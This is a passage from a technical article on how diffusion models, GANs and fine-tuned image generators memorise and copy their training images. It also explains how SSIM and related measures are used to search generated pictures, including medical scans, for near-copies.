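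One likely reason is that a small greyscale face contains less to store, with 1,024 pixel values compared with 12,288 in one of the ImageNet pictures. The 10,240 faces contain about 10 million values in total, close to the 13 million in 1,024 ImageNet pictures, and the noise-predicting models copied at similar rates on those two sets, 23% and 20%. But the flow-matching models had copying rates of 40% on the faces and 96% on the ImageNet pictures, so the number of pixel values can't be the whole explanation.

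The results for training sets of about 1,000 images show that the number of images alone is a poor predictor of copying. The 92.2% in this table comes from the model Dodson and colleagues used to test different noise levels.

| Model trained on about 1,000 images | Pictures | Copied share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Majhi and Bagchi, 100,000 steps | CIFAR-10 | 0.4% and 1.2% |
| Majhi and Bagchi, 300,000 steps | CIFAR-10 | 4.8% |
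| Sule and colleagues, predicting noise | ImageNet | 19.9% |
| Dodson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% |
| Sule and colleagues, flow matching | ImageNet | 96.2% |
| *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* | CelebA faces | 98% |

Network size probably explains some of this range. Majhi and Bagchi's network had 3.9 million parameters, while the one that copied faces 98% of the time had 109 million.

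Part of the difference may also come from how the researchers counted copies. Suppose a training image is 4 units from its nearest neighbour, and that this is the typical spacing. Under Majhi and Bagchi's criterion, an output must come within 1 unit of the image to count as a copy. Every other training image is then at least 3 units from the output, so it also counts as a copy under the ratio rule. But the ratio rule allows a greater distance when the training image is more isolated. If the image's nearest neighbour is 12 units away, an output almost 3 units from the image can still count as a copy under the ratio rule, but not under Majhi and Bagchi's fixed limit.

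The threshold of roughly 1,000 images was found using a small network, 32-pixel photographs, a fixed amount of training and a strict pixel test. It may not hold for other data such as patient scans, which are usually larger and more similar to one another. A few hundred images were too few in all these experiments, and a few thousand were enough in only some.

### Two models copy many of the same images

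The favoured images could be a matter of luck, since each training run starts from different random numbers. To find out, Majhi and Bagchi compared their two models trained on the same 200 images. One had copied 128 of the images and the other 130. If the two selections were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

128 × 130 / 200 ≈ 83 images.

Both models copied 109 of the same images, about eight standard deviations above the expected value and too many to attribute to chance. Some images are therefore easier to copy than others, at least for this kind of model. Luck still plays a part, because 19 of the images copied by the first model were not among the second model's copies, although generating more than 500 pictures might have revealed some of them.

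The two models trained on 1,000 images copied 2 and 6 of them, with one image in common. If the copied images were random, the expected overlap would be about 0.01 images. This also suggests that some images are more likely to be copied than others, but one shared image is very weak evidence.

Large models also copy some of the same images as each other. Majhi and Bagchi tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with captions that other researchers had found to trigger copies of 61 known training images. By a fixed similarity cut-off, version 1.4 copied 39 of the images, version 1.5 copied 40, and 36 were common to both. But version 1.5 is version 1.4 with further training, so it may have inherited the copies. The two small models are better evidence of overlap because they were trained separately.

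### Are isolated images the easiest to copy?

*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* proposes that a model copies an image when the training set contains too few others like it. If all possible pictures are points in space, with similar ones close together, then the pictures most like a given image lie in a ball around it. If a random picture from the same source as the training set has probability p of falling inside that ball, a training set of N images will have about N × p images there.

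If N × p is well below 1, a training image inside the ball is probably alone, so the ideal denoiser returns that image. If N × p is well above 1, the ideal denoiser averages several images, and the result can be new. For example, if p is 0.05%, the ball contains an average of 0.5 images from a training set of 1,000 and 10 from a set of 20,000. As the training set grows, a region can switch from producing copies to producing new images, and crowded regions switch first. That would explain why one model can produce both.

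The researchers trained models for 1 million steps on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. They measured how isolated a training image was by its average squared pixel distance to its 10 nearest neighbours in the training set. They then assigned every output to its nearest training image and calculated the fraction of each image's assigned outputs that were copies under the ratio rule.

Isolated images were copied more often. The theory predicts a sudden switch for images with a very large number of pixels, but in the experiments the change was gradual and weakened as the training sets grew. CelebA faces showed the same trend.

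The spacing of the training images can't produce the trend by itself. As a control, the researchers replaced the outputs with held-out photographs, and the gap between the nearest and second-nearest training image then hardly depended on isolation. Spacing could still contribute, because the ratio rule accepts a less accurate copy of an isolated image than of one with close neighbours. If a model copied both with equal accuracy, more of the isolated copies would pass.

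The results for classes of pictures also fit the theory. In CIFAR-10, photographs of aeroplanes and ships are close together in pixel distance, probably because many have blue backgrounds. Trucks and cars vary more, and outputs near them were more often copies. In CelebA, portraits with hats vary more than portraits without, and the outputs nearest to them were more often copies. When the training set was half handwritten digits and half CIFAR-10 photographs, the model copied the digits less.

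### Or do models copy typical images first?

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* reports a seemingly opposite result. It considers three possibilities. Unusual examples might be copied first, because they account for much of the remaining loss once a model has learned the general pattern. Examples with common features might be copied first, because the model trains on those features more often. Or rarity might make no difference.

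The main experiment used strings of symbols instead of pictures, which made copies easy to identify. Each string began as a single symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replaced every symbol with two others, so the final string had 16 symbols. Each symbol had four possible rules. In one round, the researchers made some rules much more common than others so that they could calculate how likely any string was. The training set contained 20,000 different strings out of more than 6 billion possible.

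At intervals during training, the researchers generated 100,000 strings and recorded when each training string first appeared among them. The more likely strings appeared earlier. No string was in the training set twice, so repetition of whole strings can't explain this pattern. The effect disappeared when the unequal rules applied to the first replacement, which corresponds roughly to the overall class of an object rather than its details.

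The same thing happened with faces. CelebA labels portraits with 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick". The researchers used 38 of them to estimate how common each portrait's combination was, then trained a model on 10,000 portraits and generated 50,000 pictures at each check during training. Portraits with common combinations were copied earlier, and at the end of training 29.2% of the outputs were copies. A second model, trained on 1,000 portraits, broadly followed the same pattern, but less neatly.

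### Why both results can be right

"Unusual" means something different in each of the two papers. A portrait with common attributes can be isolated in pixel distance because its background is odd, while a bald man in front of a plain wall may have rare attributes and many close neighbours. But this difference can't fully reconcile the results. Hats are a labelled attribute found in only about 5% of CelebA portraits, yet in the isolation experiment outputs near portraits with hats were especially likely to be copies.

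A more important difference is what the researchers counted. The chance that an output is a copy of a particular training image can be split into two parts:

chance of a copy = chance that the output is nearest to this image × chance that such an output is a copy.

The isolation experiment measured only the copying rate, which is the fraction of outputs nearest to an image that are copies of it. The face experiment recorded when an image first appeared as a copy, which depends on both this rate and the number of outputs nearest to the image. For example, an isolated image might be the nearest neighbour of 2 outputs, both copies, while a typical image is the nearest neighbour of 20 outputs, 5 of them copies. The isolated image has the higher copying rate, 100% against 25%, but the model has copied the typical image more often, so the typical image would probably have appeared as a copy first.

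This explanation works only if a typical training image attracts more outputs than an unusual one. For that to happen, the model has to produce a larger share of typical pictures than the training set contains. If 5% of both the training images and the outputs have hats, each training image with a hat attracts about as many outputs as each one without.

In the model trained on 10,000 portraits, picture quality levelled off, and then the outputs shifted towards common combinations of attributes before copying became frequent. A smaller model, with 63 million parameters, spent longer in this phase. The models trained on strings also began to overuse the most common rules and underuse the rare ones just before they started copying.

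Timing may account for the rest. The isolation experiment tested each model only once, after 1 million steps, so it can't show which images the model copied first. In the string experiment, the copies became less typical on average as training went on. A model could therefore copy typical images first and later copy isolated ones most reliably. This is the most plausible reading, but neither paper tests it directly. A direct test would track, for the same model, how many outputs fall near each training image and how many of those are copies.

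The results on variety also seem to conflict. The string models took longer to copy when the training set contained more rare combinations, but in the isolation experiment the more varied classes were copied more. The first result is about how soon copying starts across a whole training set, while the second compares parts of one training set at a late stage. Variety could delay copying and still leave the most unusual images vulnerable to it in the end, though this is also untested.

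### Resemblance can look like copying

Pasarkar and Dieng (2025), in *The Vendiscope*, also concluded that generators memorise typical images. They examined 13 generators, including GANs and diffusion models, trained on the whole of CIFAR-10. Their method weights each training image by how much it adds to the set's variety. If two images in a set of three are identical, they get a weight of 0.25 each and the different one gets 0.5.

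Pasarkar and Dieng then searched each generator's 50,000 outputs for the one most similar to each training image. Training images with low weights, which add little variety, had the closest matches. The trend held for all 13 generators, but it was weaker for those that made poorer pictures.

A close match between an output and a low-weight training image is weak evidence of copying. An image with low weight has many others like it, so a generator that makes new pictures of the same kind will produce something similar anyway. A held-out photograph of a common type would probably have a close match among the outputs too. Comparing how closely the outputs match the training image and the held-out photograph would show how much of the similarity comes from training on that particular image.

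Some of the trend could still be real. Pasarkar and Dieng found 955 near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, and the method gives repeated images low weights by design. Repetition makes copying more likely, so the generators may have copied some of the low-weight images. But that would be an effect of repetition, and is no reason to think a typical image that appears only once is at greater risk.

### Predicting which images are at risk

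Nobody has a reliable way to identify which images a model will copy most. Sule and colleagues tried curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when an image is changed slightly. At a given point in training, the copied images generally had higher average curvature than the others, but an individual image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

After a first training run, Sule and colleagues removed the 10 most-copied images from the set of 1,024 and trained a new model on the rest. Its copied share at the end of training was somewhat lower, even though it had slightly fewer images to learn from.

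When the training set is very small, nearly every image is at risk of being copied. Sule and colleagues trained a model on 128 faces, and it eventually reproduced all of them, though some much more often than others.

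## Do GANs and fine-tuned models copy too?

A diffusion model trains directly on the pictures it may later copy, but a GAN's generator learns about them only through the discriminator. For years, researchers mostly believed that GANs didn't copy in normal training. Fine-tuned models start from a network already trained on a huge collection, and it isn't obvious whether that keeps them from copying the handful of new pictures they train on afterwards.

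### How the discriminator passes on its training images

The discriminator gives each picture x a score D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Its training raises the value of

average of log D(x) over training images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images,

where G(z) is the picture the generator makes from random numbers z. The generator's training lowers the same value. At each step, the procedure calculates how the score of a generated picture would change if each pixel changed slightly, then adjusts the generator so that its pictures score higher.

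A discriminator that has memorised its training images can lead the generator to copy them or to produce bad pictures. Suppose the training set is again two one-pixel images with values 0 and 10, and the discriminator gives high scores near those values and low scores elsewhere. If the generator produces a 4 and the score rises steadily from there towards 0, its output will move towards 0 until it matches a training image that the generator never received. But if the score rises only very close to 0 and 10 and is flat in between, the generator gets no indication at 4 of which way to move.

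In theory, an ideal GAN would copy its training images, as an ideal diffusion model would. In their survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), De Mitri, Wang and Huber explain the standard result that the generator is optimal when its outputs have the same distribution as the data, and the discriminator then gives every picture a score of 0.5. If the data are 200 images, the optimal generator produces only those 200 images. In practice, GANs often don't reach this optimum.

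Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, recorded how a discriminator overfits. They trained StyleGAN2, a leading GAN of the time, on portrait collections of different sizes. The discriminator's scores for training portraits and generated ones overlapped at first. They then drifted apart, while its scores for held-out portraits moved towards those for generated ones. The discriminator was now recognising the particular portraits it had trained on rather than real portraits in general.

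One of their measures of this overfitting is

r = (T − H) / (T − G),

where T, H and G are the average raw scores for training, held-out and generated images. A value of 0 means no overfitting, and 1 means that held-out photographs score no better than generated pictures. With average scores of 2, −1 and −2, for example, r is 3/4.

In Karras and colleagues' experiments, every run started the same way, but the FID eventually began to get worse, and it did so sooner with fewer training images. By then the discriminator was responding to only a few features, so the generator could get everything else wrong without being penalised. The memorisation they measured was in the discriminator, and it usually led to poor pictures.

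### GANs can copy small training sets

Some earlier researchers had made GANs memorise by changing the training procedure, for example by keeping the random inputs fixed. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When do GANs replicate?*, left the procedure alone and varied the number of training images. They trained StyleGAN2 and BigGAN on celebrity faces, bedrooms and flowers, using as few as 200 images for faces or bedrooms and 1,000 for flowers. They then generated 1,024 pictures from each trained model and counted a picture as a copy if its pixel distance to the nearest training image was below a fixed limit. They set that limit as high as it could go while still agreeing with human judgement.

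With small training sets, the GANs produced almost exact copies of training images. The share of outputs that were copies fell as the training sets grew, for both GANs and all three kinds of picture.

Feng and colleagues describe this fall as exponential. That is accurate for their measure of complexity, which estimates in how many independent ways the pictures vary. But they also found that the number of images N grows exponentially with complexity, and when the two formulas are combined the result is a power law,

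copied share ∝ N^(−k),

where k depends on the GAN and the kind of picture. Under a power law, each doubling of the training set divides the copied share by the same factor. Going from 200 images to 400 helps as much, proportionally, as going from 2,000 to 4,000.

They also tried to predict the copied share for larger sets from the smallest set alone, with a median error of about 4.6 percentage points. Predictions of how many images would reduce copying to a chosen level were less reliable. Their median error was about 1,600 images, but the error for BigGAN on bedrooms was nearly 15 million.

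Feng and colleagues then asked people to rate the pictures' quality. In three of the six combinations of GAN and subject, ratings were high for the smallest training sets, dropped for medium ones and rose again for large ones. Their explanation is that a GAN can store a few images and learn the general pattern from many, but can do neither well with a medium-sized set. The other three combinations showed only half of this curve. The runs that Karras and colleagues saw worsen may fall in the middle dip. Sharp, realistic output from a GAN trained on a few hundred images is a reason to look for copies.

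### Jumping from one training image to the next

Many researchers test GANs for small datasets on the same few collections: 100 photographs each of Barack Obama, pandas and an internet-famous cat, plus 160 cat faces and 389 dog faces. They can check for one sign of copying on sets this small without setting a distance limit. They move the GAN's input gradually from one list of random numbers to another and generate a picture at each step. A GAN trained on many faces turns one face smoothly into another. With few training images, the output may barely change for several steps and then jump to a different picture.

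*A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes these "stairlike" transitions. One explanation is that the random inputs vary continuously while the training images are isolated points, so a generator that reproduces those points has to switch quickly between them. Li and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on how much this mismatch matters.

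A staircase can also come from mode collapse, in which a GAN produces the same few pictures whatever the input. Those pictures need not be in the training set, so one has to compare the flat steps with their nearest training images before concluding that the GAN has copied.

Adapting a pretrained GAN doesn't reliably prevent copying either. In *Smoothness Similarity Regularization for Few-Shot GAN Adaptation*, Sushko, Wang and Gall (2023) used five existing methods to adapt a GAN trained on churches to 10 pictures of shells. Two of the methods produced only copies of the 10 shells, another two produced shells shaped like churches, and the fifth became unstable. The two copying methods had the best (lowest) FID scores, 152 and 181, even though the comparison was with held-out shells. The others scored 182, 188 and 205. Robb and colleagues' GAN had shown the same problem with 10 Kannada characters.

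One set of 100 images can also contain much less variety than another. Sushko, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Novel Scene Compositions from Single Images and Videos*, trained FastGAN, a model designed for small datasets, on the frames of short video clips. It had about 100 frames to learn from, as many images as some standard collections contain, but neighbouring frames were nearly identical, and FastGAN memorised them. Adjacent slices of a single medical scan could cause the same problem.

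Copying was still an open problem in 2025. De Mitri and colleagues write that GANs already suffered from mode collapse and unstable training, and that small datasets add overfitting, in which a GAN can only reproduce its training images.

### Thirteen generators that made no pixel-level copies

Majhi and Bagchi, by contrast, found no copies among 6,500 pictures generated by GANs and variational autoencoders, although their diffusion models had copied heavily when trained on 100 or 200 photographs. They trained seven GANs on 50 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and six variational autoencoders on 200 to 50,000. They then generated 500 pictures with each model and applied the same strict pixel test as before.

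Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. Fifty CIFAR-10 photographs contain 153,600 pixel values, and the generator had 1.2 million parameters.

Majhi and Bagchi attribute the difference to the training tasks. A GAN is trained only to match distributions, and they argue that nothing in this task forces an exact match in every pixel. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a generator that exactly matched the distribution of 50 images would produce only those 50 images. The argument is more convincing for real discriminators, which are networks of limited size, because the generator gets no penalty for errors that the discriminator doesn't detect. A diffusion model, by contrast, is penalised for the error in every pixel.

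The 13 results are weaker evidence about privacy than they seem. The GAN trained on 50 photographs had clearly learned something specific to them, because 83.6% of its outputs were closer to a training image than to any of 50 held-out ones. The GANs' outputs were also generally farther from real photographs than real photographs were from one another, so they had little chance of passing the strict pixel test, even if some were distorted training images that a person would recognise.

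Other experiments suggest that GANs often do badly on small datasets without copying them. In *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020), GANs trained on fewer examples produced outputs farther from those examples, the opposite of what copying would do. This is consistent with the discriminator no longer giving useful feedback. In *Medical Imaging Complexity and its Effects on GAN Performance* (2024), StyleGAN3's FID was on average 48% lower with 2,500 medical images than with 500. A GAN that faithfully reproduced a representative sample of 500 images would probably have scored well already.

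So the lack of copies among the 13 generators seems to reflect poor image quality more than safety. Diffusion models seem to copy more readily than GANs, and experiments on brain scans support this. But Feng and colleagues showed that a strong GAN can copy a small training set. A GAN good enough to replace real data is more likely to resemble theirs than the small ones here.

### Filling in hidden pixels

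Masked diffusion models generate a picture by filling in hidden values instead of removing noise. Training hides a random part of each image, and the network learns to predict the hidden values from the visible ones. To generate a picture, the model starts with every value hidden and fills them in in random order.

The perfect solution to this task also returns training images. It predicts the other values from only the training images that match every visible value. Suppose there are 300 training images, and each visible value matches about one image in 20, independently of the others. One value leaves about 15 images. After two or three values, usually only one image remains, and it determines all the other values.

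*A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (November 2026) tested real networks trained on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10. When the subset was small, the model could rebuild a training image from about 154 of its 3,072 values, with the other 95% hidden. This tests memory but doesn't show that the model would produce the image unprompted, so the paper also examined 1,000 pictures that each model generated from scratch. As the training set shrank, a larger share of these pictures were copies.

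Two ways of counting copies gave this result. One was a looser form of the ratio rule, with a factor of about 1.7 instead of three. The other counted the output values that exactly matched a training image, which suits a model that chooses each value from a fixed set.

Even a single-layer network could memorise in this way. Trained on 78 black-and-white handwritten digits, it rebuilt their hidden lower halves with only a few wrong pixels. An equally simple network that removes noise can't do this, because it can represent only a single cluster of images around an average. Masked diffusion therefore doesn't protect against copying, and in very simple networks it makes memorisation easier.

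### Fine-tuning on a handful of pictures

People with a small collection of pictures usually fine-tune a pretrained model such as Stable Diffusion, continuing its training on their own pictures, rather than train a large generator from scratch. DreamBooth, a method from 2022, adjusts the whole network using a few photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, and links that subject to a rare word. A prompt with that word then produces the dog in new settings. Training also includes pictures of ordinary dogs generated by the original model, so that the fine-tuned model doesn't turn every dog into the new one.

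LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes far fewer numbers. A network stores its parameters in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + B · A.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 4, B has 1,000 rows and 4 columns, A has 4 rows and 1,000 columns, and training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. A higher rank gives LoRA more room to store details.

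Bourou, Castaño Segade and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models*, compared four ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2 on microscope images of cells. They trained the entire network, only its attention layers, only matrices added to it (LoRA), or only the strengths of fixed patterns within each of its weight matrices (SVDiff). For each method and training set size, they fine-tuned two models on non-overlapping sets of images, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues had done with faces. They compared the images the two models generated from the same starting noise, and compared each generated image with its nearest training image.

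With 10 training images, all four methods tended to memorise. With 50, the LoRA and SVDiff outputs began to differ from the training images, and those from paired models began to resemble each other. Models fine-tuned by adjusting all parameters or all attention layers still had trouble producing new pictures as the training sets grew. DreamBooth also adjusts the whole network, so it may have the same problem, although its extra training pictures might help.

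Agreement between the paired models is weaker evidence here than it was for Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who trained their networks from scratch. Both fine-tuned models start from the same network, so methods that change it only slightly could leave them similar. The falling similarity to the training images is better evidence that LoRA copied less.

LoRA can still copy training images that are repeated often enough. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, induced copying by adding 50 images to the training data, each repeated 50 times. They compared outputs with training images using SSCD, an embedding designed to detect copies, which gives identical images a score of 1.

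| Pretrained model | Training pictures | Similarity with repeats | Similarity after removing repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pokémon | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Celebrity faces | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| SDXL | Pokémon | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| SDXL | Celebrity faces | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Even the scores without repeats are fairly high. Under the benchmark that Majhi and Bagchi used for Stable Diffusion, anything above 0.5 counts as a copy. In their tests, pictures generated from ordinary captions had a median similarity of only about 0.05 to the matching training image. But their images came from all over the web, whereas celebrity portraits look alike even without copying. Without scores for held-out portraits, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.53 is due to copying.

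People also share LoRA files without the images used to train them. Yu and colleagues note that public platforms host hundreds of thousands of these files. Someone who downloads one can generate as many pictures as they like, but can't search the training images for the nearest matches.

### The CRAFT check on medical images

The most reassuring measurements are in *CRAFT* (2026), in which Chung, El Darzi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on four kinds of medical image. Their method, also called CRAFT, uses LoRA and rewards the model for images that match medical criteria. Part of the reward is for resembling a particular training image in an embedding, so they had good reason to check for copying. They computed the SSIM between each tested output and every training image, for CRAFT and three other fine-tuning methods.

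| Kind of image | Training images | Highest SSIM, CRAFT | Highest SSIM, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3,100 | 0.910 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-ray | 495 | 0.883 | 0.872 |
| Breast tissue | 1,040 | 0.418 | 0.678 |
| Retina | 454 | 0.874 | 0.934 |

Even with only 454 training images, no method produced an output that scored above 0.95, the chosen threshold for a near-copy. The meaning of a score just below 0.95 depends on how similar different real images of the same kind are to each other.

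A second check used perceptual hashes, short codes that change little when a picture changes slightly. It flagged 2 of 200 chest X-rays from CRAFT and 2 of 200 from ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Chung and colleagues reasonably see no sign of a problem specific to CRAFT, but the four flagged pictures could still be copies. Finding none above the SSIM limit in 200 outputs would also be consistent with a copied share of up to about 1.5%.

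They also compared each output's distances to the nearest training image and the nearest held-out image, using an embedding not used in training. The average distances were almost the same. The largest gap was for ordinary LoRA on retinal images, which averaged 0.176 to the nearest training image and 0.187 to the nearest held-out one. There were 454 training images and only 196 held-out ones, so the nearest training image would tend to be slightly closer even without overfitting.

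The main weakness of Chung and colleagues' check is that its prompts described held-out images. The results therefore show that the models rarely, if ever, copied when given new descriptions. A fairer test of memorisation would use the training descriptions as well, because each training image had its own detailed description, and Gu and colleagues found that unique labels caused a lot of copying. The check also covered only models fine-tuned on the full training sets, but Chung and colleagues fine-tuned 10-shot and 20-shot versions too, with training sets close to the size at which Bourou and colleagues found memorisation with every method.

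## How does structural similarity find the closest training image?

Chung and colleagues checked their medical images with SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures patch by patch and gives a score of at most 1. SSIM works very well for detecting a copy that lies in the same position as the original, but the score can drop sharply if the copy is shifted, rotated or mirrored.

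### The search, step by step

Anyone who has the training images and a batch of outputs can run the search, without access to the generator itself:

1. Bring all images to the same size, orientation and range of brightness values.
2. Score one generated image against every training image.
3. Keep the highest score and the training image that produced it.
4. Do the same for every other generated image.
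5. Sort the resulting pairs by score, with the most similar first.
6. Look at the top pairs side by side.

In *Deep convolutional generative adversarial network for generation of computed tomography images*, Blarr, Klinder and colleagues (2024) ran this search on a GAN that generates X-ray cross-sections of plastic reinforced with carbon fibre. They compared a batch of 128 outputs with all 29,280 training images, once using SSIM and once using pixel distance. The training set included mirrored and upside-down versions of each image, so the search could also find flipped copies.

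The first step matters more for medical scans than for photographs. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* (Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues, 2024) explains that in MRI, the same tissue can have different values depending on the scanner and its software. In the scans of 295 people used in *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Fallah and Herzog, 2026), the value that only the brightest 0.5% of a scan exceeded ranged from 47 to 2,272. Fallah and Herzog clipped the extremes of each scan and rescaled the rest to lie between 0 and 1. Without such a step, the search might pair images from similar scanners instead of similar brains.

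The number of comparisons grows with the size of the training set. *Beware of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Medical Images* (Akbar, Wang and Eklund, 2023) compared 1,000 outputs per generator with every training image. That took about 23 million comparisons for the smaller set of brain slices and 91 million for the larger one. With 300 training images, 1,000 outputs need only 300,000 comparisons.

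How much the last step reveals depends on how many outputs are checked. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) checked five generated faces, retrieving the five closest training images for each face under each of five measures, and found no near-copies by eye. Using several measures makes it less likely that all of them miss a match, but five outputs are far too few to rule out memorisation. If 45% of a model's outputs were copies, a sample of five would still contain none about one time in 20.

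### The formula

To compute SSIM, a program slides a small window over both images and compares what lies inside it at each position. Write x and y for the contents of the window in the two images. Each has an average brightness μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its pixels vary. The covariance σₓᵧ is positive if the bright pixels of one window lie where the other is bright too, and negative if they lie where the other is dark. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, give the three terms as

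- brightness = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)
- contrast = (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)
- pattern = (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)

The score of the window is the product of the three. With the usual choice C₃ = C₂/2, the contrast and pattern terms combine, which leaves

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

The score for the whole image is the average over all window positions. It equals 1 only if the two images are identical, and swapping them doesn't change it.

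The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable where an image is very dark or flat. They depend on L, the range of possible pixel values, with C₁ = (0.01 L)² and C₂ = (0.03 L)². For ordinary images L is 255, so C₁ is about 6.5 and C₂ about 58.5. The standard window is 11 × 11 pixels, weighted by a bell curve so that the centre counts most. The standard procedure also shrinks larger images until the shorter side is 256 pixels.

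Programs differ in how they weight and move the window. The video tool FFMPEG uses an 8 × 8 window with equal weights and moves it four pixels at a time, while others use bell-curve weights and move it one pixel at a time. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) adds that the original definition doesn't specify how to represent colour, and that the index can give unexpected or undefined results for real image pairs. A score of 0.9 from one program may therefore not represent the same similarity as 0.9 from another, so a search should use the same program and settings throughout.

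### Four pixels as an example

A window of four equally weighted pixels with the values 50, 100, 150 and 200 has a mean of 125 and a variance of 3,125.

Adding 10 to each pixel raises the mean to 135 and leaves the variance alone. The contrast and pattern terms are both 1, so

SSIM = (2 × 125 × 135 + 6.5) / (125² + 135² + 6.5) ≈ 0.997.

Now move each value one place along instead, with the last one going to the front, which gives 200, 50, 100 and 150. The mean and variance are the same as before, so the brightness and contrast terms are 1. But the covariance is −625, so

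SSIM = (2 × (−625) + 58.5) / (3,125 + 3,125 + 58.5) ≈ −0.19.

The four values are the same, but the score is much lower than the brightened version's. The table adds two more changes and two other measures. Pixel distance is defined as in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, with values scaled between 0 and 1. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, σₓᵧ / (σₓσᵧ).

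| Change to 50, 100, 150, 200 | SSIM | Correlation | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to each | 0.997 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Halve the contrast | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Move each value one place round | −0.19 | −0.20 | 0.34 |
| Reverse the order | −0.98 | −1.00 | 0.44 |

A one-pixel shift changes real images less than it changes this example, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Smooth areas change very little, while fine texture and sharp edges, such as the folds of a brain, change most.

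### Which copies get a high score?

SSIM gives high scores to copies that differ from the original in overall brightness, as long as the picture isn't too dark. The brightness term depends on the relative change. Adding 10 to a patch with a mean of 125 barely lowers the term, but adding 10 to a patch with a mean of 10 lowers it to 0.80.

Adding 10 to every pixel value in a completely black patch lowers its structural similarity score to 0.06. This matters in medical imaging because many scans have a black background. If a generator copies a scan perfectly except for a slightly grey background, the background windows score close to zero and lower the average.

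A black background can also make unrelated scans look alike. Where both images are black, both fractions in the formula are exactly 1. If 60% of the windows are black in both scans and the rest score 0.2, the overall score is 0.68. The simplest fix for both problems is to leave the background out of the average.

A wrong value for L has a similar effect. Many medical images are stored in a format with 65,536 possible values, even if they use only a few hundred. If the program sets L to 65,535, the constants outweigh the real differences, and the four pixels moved one place round score 0.998 instead of −0.19. Dohmen and colleagues warn that a range set too high pushes SSIM towards 1, and they recommend one that covers both images. For a search, it makes sense to use the same range for all pairs so that scores are comparable.

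SSIM is also fairly tolerant of the flaws that generators introduce. Dohmen and colleagues list its tendency to underestimate blur as a known weakness for judging image quality. Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, argue that the same weakness helps in a search for copies. They cite an experiment in which Breger and colleagues reconstructed brain scans from less and less of the scanner's raw data. The images got visibly worse, but their SSIM with the originals stayed fairly stable. A measure used to find copies should still give a high score to a slightly degraded copy of a patient's scan.

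SSIM's main weakness is that it compares each window only with the window at the same place in the other image, so a mirrored copy usually scores no better than an unrelated picture. Generators can produce mirrored copies if their training images were randomly flipped. Complex-wavelet SSIM (CW-SSIM) breaks each image into wave patterns and ignores small changes in where the waves start, so it tolerates slight shifts, rotations and changes of scale, but not mirroring.

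One can also align the images in each pair, a step called registration, before computing SSIM. To account for flips, it is enough to compare each output with four versions of each training image: the original, one flipped left to right, one flipped top to bottom, and one flipped both ways.

### Pixel distance and correlation

Pixel distance takes less compute than SSIM but is very sensitive to brightness. In the four-pixel example, halving the contrast produces almost three times the distance that adding 10 does. A training image with similar brightness but different content can therefore be closer to the generated image than the true original is.

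Correlation over the whole image is unaffected by uniform changes in brightness or contrast. Akbar and colleagues chose it partly because it is sensitive to fine detail and easy to interpret, and partly for speed, since SSIM took more than 10 times as long to compute in a small test. But a single correlation mostly reflects large shapes. Two different brain slices both show a bright oval on a black background, so they can correlate strongly even if their folds differ. SSIM reduces this problem by comparing small windows, each with its own average.

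Blarr and colleagues found that the better measure depended on the image. For one generated image, pixel distance and SSIM both found a decent match, and the pixel-distance match seemed slightly closer. For another, SSIM found a much better match. They concluded that pixel distance works when clear bundles of fibres lie in the same place in both images, and that SSIM is more robust when fibres are shifted or turned.

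That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the formula, and it comes from looking at a few pictures. They may have been judging which training image looked most similar in kind, whereas a copy check has to identify one particular image. SSIM can give a high score to an image with a similar texture even if no fibre lies in the same place. Larger tests on brain scans, described below, found that flips and rotations ruined SSIM and pixel distance about equally.

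Computing the SSIM scores was also slow, taking Blarr and colleagues more than 11 hours without a graphics processor. Training the GAN took about five and a half hours on four graphics processors.

### DeepSSIM: a network that predicts SSIM

An embedding makes the search much faster, because the network processes each image only once and the program then compares the resulting lists instead of whole pictures. The usual score is cosine similarity,

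similarity(a, b) = f(a) · f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖),

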